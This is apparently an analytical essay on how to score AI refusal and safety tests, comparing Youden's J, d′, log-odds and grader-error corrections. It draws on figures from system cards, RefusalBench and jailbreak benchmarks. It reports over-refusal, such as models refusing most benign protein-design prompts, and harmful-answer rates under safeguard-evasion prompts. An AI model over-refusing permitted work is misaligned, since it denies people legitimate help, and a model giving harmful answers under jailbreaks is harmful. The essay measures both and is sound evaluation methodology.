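Fable 5.1 looks much worse on the raw scale, slightly worse on the arcsine scale and infinitely better in log-odds. The log-odds result is infinite because Anthropic reported the model's over-refusal rate as 0%. Counting half a refusal instead of zero makes the gain from fewer refusals finite, but that gain would still be about 7 times the loss from more harmful answers if the test had 10,000 harmless requests, and 11 times if it had 50,000.

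These exchange rates come from the slopes of the scales. At Opus 5's rates of 3.66% for harmful answers and 0.09% for over-refusal, the arcsine scale is 6.3 times as steep for over-refusal. For small changes, adding arcsine differences therefore counts one percentage point of over-refusal as much as 6.3 points of harmful answers. With log-odds, the figure is 39. The arcsine's slope reflects sampling noise, which is unrelated to how much damage a failure does. The exchange rate also changes with the results. If Opus 5's over-refusal rate were 0.9% instead of 0.09%, the arcsine exchange rate would fall from 6.3 to 2.

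### Youden's J

The raw scale has an exchange rate too. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that dates from 1950, uses it openly:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, and so does one that refuses nothing.

Youden said the index treats both kinds of error as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this is true only if the two groups are the same size. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. One harmful answer then changes the harmful failure rate 1,000 times as much as one refusal of a harmless request changes the over-refusal rate. A developer who maximised J would therefore accept up to 1,000 extra refusals to prevent one harmful answer.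 That might be sensible if the answer would help someone make biological weapons, but unreasonable if it would only be a rude joke.

In Smits's example of a medical test with three possible cut-offs, the cut-off with the highest J is the same whether 25% or 75% of the people tested are ill. But if a missed illness and a false alarm are equally bad, the best cut-off differs between the two populations. Smits accepts that J suits some settings, such as screening for a rare disease, and objects only to using it by default.

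J also counts only refusals, but a model can respond harmlessly without refusing. Anthropic's harmless response rate also counts safe redirections of harmful requests, so it can't replace the refusal rate in J. A model that redirected every harmful request and answered every harmless one would have no failures on either set, but its J would be 0. An evaluator can instead subtract the over-refusal rate from the harmless response rate, which gives 0.947 for Fable 5.1 and 0.963 for Opus 5 on the API. That score weighs the two failure rates as J does but should have a different name.

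### Separation and threshold

A model's J can rise because the model has become better at recognising harmful requests or because it has become more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory tries to tell these apart. It assumes that each request provides some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, uses the standard definitions. The separation, d′, is the distance between the evidence for harmful and harmless requests, in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two. With H for the share of harmful requests refused and F for the share of harmless requests refused,

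d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means more refusals. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Zhang and colleagues apply their half-refusal correction for zeros here too.

J and d′ can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

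| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 950 | 965 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 1 |
| J | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| d′ | 4.93 | 4.77 |
| c | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Model B has the higher J because it refuses 15 more harmful requests than Model A and one more harmless one, but Model A has the higher d′. If the signal-detection model is right, lowering A's threshold until it refused harmless requests as often as B does would raise its refusal rate on harmful requests to about 97.5%, compared with 96.5% for B.

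The evidence for A's lead in d′ is very weak. If B had not refused that one harmless request, its d′ would be 5.10 and it would lead on both measures. Changing the correction to add 1 to each count and 2 to each total, instead of 0.5 and 1, cuts A's lead from 0.16 to 0.05. Even the 0.16 lead is only about a third of its standard error. B's lead in J is stronger, but still only 1.5 standard errors if the models answered separate requests.

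Unlike the other measure, d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both request sets. When a model refuses one harmless request in 1,000, d′ depends on the far tail of that curve, and we can't check the shape of the tail with a test of this size.

J also relies on an unstated model. Memory researchers use the same subtraction to measure how well people tell old items from new ones. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) write in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that the subtraction assumes people either detect an item's status or guess. They simulated experiments comparing two conditions with equal true separation but different thresholds. A sound measure should find a false difference in about 5% of such experiments, but both the subtraction and d′ found one too often in many of the simulations. Levi and colleagues recommend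 a related measure, dₐ, which allows the two spreads to differ. Estimating the ratio of the spreads requires refusal rates at more than one threshold, and a standard safety test measures the rate at only one.

### Changes that mostly move the threshold

System prompts can move a model's threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models moved in that direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests might have concluded that the stricter prompts made the models better at spotting harm.

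The evidence is weaker for the three proprietary models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because each responded to only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the test. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, the correction for zeros would keep d′ below 3.8 even for a perfect model. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals when calculating d′, so responding to a harmful request with safe help lowered a model's score. They analysed those responses separately.

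Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank image to requests also moved the threshold. They tested 17 open vision-language models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. In each setting, they sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones, with and without the image. The threshold shifted clearly in 17 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The table shows three of the models, with the text-only result first in each pair.

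| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% to 92.5% | 4.5% to 15.6% | 0.72 to 0.77 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% to 29.3% | 20.9% to 4.8% | 0.41 to 0.25 | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% to 23.8% | 3.6% to 4.2% | 0.45 to 0.20 | +0.29 | −0.75 |

With the image, LLaVA refused fewer requests of both kinds, and its d′ hardly changed. Pixtral refused far fewer harmful requests but slightly more harmless ones, so its d′ fell. From the harmful requests alone, it would seem that the image had made both models worse at recognising harm. J dropped sharply for both and rose a little for Gemma, whose d′ also hardly changed.

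Across the 22 settings, d′ showed no clear change in 11 (the 95% interval included zero), fell in 8 and rose in 3. The main finding doesn't depend on the normal curves. In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly on both request sets, they moved in the same direction on both.

### How J reorders the models in RefusalBench

Refusal rates and J can rank models very differently. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found this in *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The benign version involved an ordinary human protein, the borderline version involved a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version involved a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Each model answered every prompt five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

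Weidener and colleagues' main version of J subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Their second version replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 separate prompts that any safe model should refuse.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
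| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but comes thirteenth on the main version of J, because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 rises from seventh to first. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% between the two versions, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The Claude rates are for Anthropic's service as a whole, which may include filters outside the model.

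Grok's first place depends on how J weights harmful answers against refusals of harmless requests. Ranking by d′ with the same correction for zeros reverses the order, with about 3.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 for Grok. Sonnet's figure depends heavily on how the correction treats its perfect record. If the evaluator counts 47 prompts instead of 235 responses, Sonnet's lead in d′ shrinks from about 0.6 to 0.1. The two models clearly have different thresholds, but these results aren't enough to determine which one better separates harmful from harmless prompts.

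The choice of harmful requests matters even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a J of 0.13 with the dual-use prompts and 0.92 with the should-refuse prompts. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them, and a biologist might prefer a model that helps. Gemini also gave partial help on 64% of the dual-use prompts, leaving out some of the substance, and J counts this as full compliance. The should-refuse prompts have a clearer right answer, but 15 are too few for a precise estimate. A model that refused all of them could still fail to refuse up to 18% of similar prompts.

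The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the should-refuse version of J. It also shows the refusal rates at each risk level, so a reader who disagrees with that choice can make a different comparison.

### Stating the weights openly

*From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a medical article on Youden's index, calls the choice of which diagnostic error matters more a clinical decision, not a statistical one. In a refusal test, the corresponding decision is about harm. An evaluator can state it as a number k, the number of refused harmless requests that would be as bad as one harmful answer. The total cost, measured in refusals, is then

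cost = k × harmful requests × harmful failure rate + harmless requests × over-refusal rate

The numbers of requests should come from the service's expected traffic. The count of harmless requests should include only those on similarly sensitive subjects, because the over-refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the model refuses ordinary requests, such as those for recipes.

Suppose an API service receives 100 such harmless requests for every harmful one. Per 100,000 harmless requests, Fable 5.1 would refuse 90 fewer than Opus 5, but it would give about 17 more harmful answers to the accompanying 1,000 harmful requests. Opus 5 is therefore the better choice if k is above 5.4. With 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, k would have to be above 54.

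Anthropic's wide margin for Fable 5.1's harmless response rate makes the break-even point uncertain. In the first case, it could be anywhere from about 3.8 to 9.6. But an evaluator can choose a model without an exact value of k, since, as Smits points out, a rough view of which error is worse is often enough. Anyone who considers a harmful answer at least ten times as bad as a refusal would choose Opus 5 across that whole range.

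k can also differ between policy areas. An evaluator might reasonably give a much lower k to Fable 5.1's flagged responses about illegal substances, many of which discouraged drug use, than to instructions for a weapon. Readers may disagree, so a report should show each model's harmful failure rate and over-refusal rate side by side, and state the chosen k and traffic mix next to any combined score.

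## Grading errors that no change of scale removes

Any measure built from failure rates, including a weighted cost, depends on labels that the grader sometimes gets wrong. Testing more requests reduces sampling error but not the share of wrong labels, because a test ten times as large produces about ten times as many. When a model rarely fails, wrong labels can outnumber real failures.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

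For a grader that flags harmful answers, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. A specificity of 99.5% therefore means that the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, which is its false-alarm rate. If t is the model's true failure rate, then

reported rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The table applies this formula to 10,000 answers, using a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

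| True failure rate | Harmful answers flagged | False alarms | Reported rate | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 45 | 9.45% | 5% |
| 1% | 90 | 50 | 1.40% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 50 | 0.59% | 85% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 0.50% | 100% |

In the last three rows, the grader labels more than 99% of answers correctly, but the reported rate is badly wrong. A tenfold improvement in the true rate, from 1% to 0.1%, would be reported as a fall from 1.40% to 0.59%. False alarms outnumber correct flags whenever the true rate is below 0.55%.

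*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. The grader in the table tends to overstate true rates below 4.8% and understate those above it.

A specificity of 99.5% may be too high. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou and colleagues had two people check 185 answers to harmful requests. The published agreement statistics imply that 15 of these answers were harmful. Each of the study's two automated graders missed one of the 15. One grader wrongly flagged six of the 170 safe answers and the other flagged seven, or about 4% each. At that rate, a model that truly failed on 1% of requests would get about four false alarms for every correct flag.

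Choosing a different grader may replace missed unsafe answers with false alarms, or the reverse. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated graders on Chinese questions reworded to get around safeguards. No grader both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. When the questions were asked plainly, the four models tested gave unsafe answers 0.93% to 3.35% of the time. For the safest model, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms for each unsafe answer.

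### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the same grader reports failure rates of 1.0% for Model A and 0.6% for Model B. Subtracting the 0.5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.5% and 0.1%, and dividing by 0.895 gives the corrected rates.

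| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model A failure rate | 1.0% | 0.56% |
| Model B failure rate | 0.6% | 0.11% |
| Raw difference (points) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Failure ratio | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| h | 0.045 | 0.083 |

The correction triples the failure ratio and nearly doubles h, but it hardly moves the raw difference. False alarms add nearly the same amount to both reported rates, so subtraction removes them:

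difference in reported rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

This is an advantage of raw differences, because the other three scales stretch the region near zero, where a fixed number of false alarms distorts the rates most.

If a grader raises no false alarms but misses half of each model's failures, both reported rates are half their true values. The failure ratio is still correct, but the raw difference is also halved and h is about 30% too small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared an automated grader with human labels on 200 answers and found 14 disagreements. In 13 of them, the grader had passed a harmful answer. Raw differences based on that grader would probably understate the gap between a safer model and a less safe one.

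False alarms could distort some of the Claude results. If the grader has the same false-alarm rate for every model, that rate can't be much above the lowest reported failure rate, which was 0.46% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. If the false-alarm rate is 0.3% and the grader misses no failures, Claude Opus 5's failure rate on claude.ai would be 6.8 times Claude Fable 5.1's, instead of the reported 3.1 times. On the API, where both models failed more often, the ratio would rise only from 1.46 to 1.50.

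### How uncertain the correction is

The corrected ratio of 5 depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. The table repeats the correction for nearby values, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | Model A | Model B | Raw difference (points) | Failure ratio | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.78% | 0.33% | 0.45 | 2.3 | 0.061 |
| 99.5% | 0.56% | 0.11% | 0.45 | 5.0 | 0.083 |
| 99.4% | 0.45% | 0% | 0.45 | infinite | 0.134 |
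| 99.3% | 0.34% | −0.11% | 0.45 | undefined | undefined |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can turn a ratio of 5 into an infinite one. To measure specificity, the evaluator needs people to label a sample of safe answers. If they check 1,000 and find that the grader wrongly flagged five, the exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. That interval covers every row of the table and extends beyond it. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 percentage points would take about 20,000 human-labeled safe answers.

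Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate. With r for the reported rate, t for the corrected rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

variance ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful answers that people have labelled. For Model A, with 10,000 test answers, 1,000 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 0.27 points on an estimate of 0.56%. Even with unlimited test answers, it would be 0.25 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity term, so when failures are rare, the evaluator should label mostly safe answers.

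The arcsine's simple standard error, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), also doesn't apply to corrected rates, which are noisier than rates counted directly. Suppose the two models each answered a separate set of 10,000 requests. Before the correction, the gap is 3.2 standard errors on both the raw and arcsine scales. Correcting with known error rates divides the raw difference and its standard error by the same number, so the gap is still 3.2 standard errors. But dividing the corrected h of 0.083 by the simple standard error gives 5.9, even though the correction added no evidence.

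A bootstrap can include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The calibration sample gave a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resampled the papers, drew new values for both error rates and reapplied the correction. It set the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate was below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That avoids impossible negative rates, but such a zero doesn't show that there were no real cases. With only three false alarms in 94, the false-alarm rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%.

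*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignments, handles this more cautiously. Its grader flags too many violations, so the paper keeps the uncorrected estimates as its main results and reports corrected rates as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible for refusal tests too, because readers can see how much the results depend on the correction.

If the grader flags nothing, the correction can't recover the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns and reported a rate of 0% for one batch. With no flags in 300 independent answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of answers the grader would flag. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the limit on the true failure rate is 1.1%, but if it catches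 20%, the limit is 5%. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell which limit applies.

### When the grader treats two models differently

False alarms cancel in a raw difference only if the grader makes them equally often for both models. Suppose neither of two models ever gives a harmful answer, but one explains its refusals at length and the grader more often mistakes those explanations for harmful answers. If the grader's specificity is 98.5% for that model and 99.5% for the other, the reported failure rates will be 1.5% and 0.5%. A large enough test would find this difference highly significant on any scale, even though it comes entirely from grading error.

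A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. These numbers imply that the grader flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of safe ones from one system, but 90% and 30% from the other. The problem also occurs in practice. The paper cites earlier research which found that two kinds of grader often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

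Correcting both models' results with the same grader error rates can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with two models answering biology questions, where the graders were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Using the same error rates for both gave a confident estimate that the less accurate model was more accurate. The correction divides any error in the shared rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the error grows as the grader gets worse. Fiedler recommends estimating this divisor separately for each model before trusting a correction.

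A grader's error rates may also differ between the calibration sample and the test itself. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. In a sample with human labels, their automated grader flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. But the benchmark's reported failure rate was 18.65%, about half of what the grader would have flagged at that error rate even if every answer were safe. Putting these figures into the correction gives an impossible true failure rate of −42%. The grader must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the calibration sample. Maple and colleagues compare systems against a common reference to absorb some of the grading error, but they warn that the error "may not cancel uniformly".

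### What counts as a failure

So far, we have assumed that every answer is either harmful or safe and that the grader sometimes gets it wrong. Many real answers are harder to classify. In Larsen's study of how refusals vary between samples, two language models graded the same roughly 35,000 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the failure rate under each grader, with and without partial compliance counted as a failure.

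| Grader | Full compliance only | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.3% | 19.6% |

Changing the grader raises the rate by about half, from 5.6% to 8.3%, and counting partial compliance more than doubles it. On the arcsine scale, the change of grader produces an h of 0.11, about the same as the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, so an evaluator could easily mistake it for a change of model.

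The disagreement can be far larger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported three success rates for harmful requests in the same 150 cases. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave 96.0%. A trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model with written scoring instructions gave 2.7%. The three procedures selected answers to score from the same generated set in different ways, so some of the gap comes from selection. The disagreement alone doesn't show which procedure was wrong, although an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless.

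A response can also be neither an explicit refusal nor harmful help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on harmful chemistry requests and found a harmful success rate of 2.7% and an explicit refusal rate of 46.0%, using a different grader for each. An evaluator who counted every answer without an explicit refusal as a failure would report a failure rate of 54.0%, twenty times the harmful success rate. The choice of scale can't settle which rate to use, because the two rates measure different behaviour.

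Anthropic's "deliberately conservative" grading, which flagged many answers that discouraged drug use, raises the same issue. Under a less strict definition, Fable 5.1's API failure rate would be lower than 5.33%, and its gap with Opus 5 might shrink. Anthropic says strict grading lets it see more kinds of potential failure, which is a good reason to use it during development. But strict grading also makes the published rate a poor estimate of how often the model gives seriously harmful help.

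### Rates from different reports

Rates depend heavily on the requests, the grader and the definition of failure, so comparing figures from different system cards is risky even when one company published both. For example, Fable 5's failure rate on claude.ai fell from 1.49% in the July 2026 card to 0.46% in the September one. Anthropic attributes the drop to test updates. The table compares this change with the gap between two different models in the September card.

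| | Fable 5, July card against September card | Opus 5 against Fable 5.1, September card |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference (points) | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Failure ratio | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| h | 0.109 | 0.105 |

The September card shows almost no difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5's July rate with Fable 5.1's September rate of 0.47% would suggest that the new model had cut failures by two-thirds. On all four scales, that gap is slightly smaller than the change in Fable 5's own score between July and September.

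Anthropic also replaced one of its multi-turn tests in September. The new test covers influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, and has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. It includes subtler requests than the old test, and its updated criteria count partial help as harmful even if the model stops before finishing the task, so a model could score worse on the new test without behaving any differently.

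The same caution applies to results from independent organisations. In an earlier release of the MLCommons benchmark, adversarial prompts raised failure rates by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in the October 2026 release. Maple and colleagues say the smaller increase isn't direct evidence that models have become safer, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and graders.
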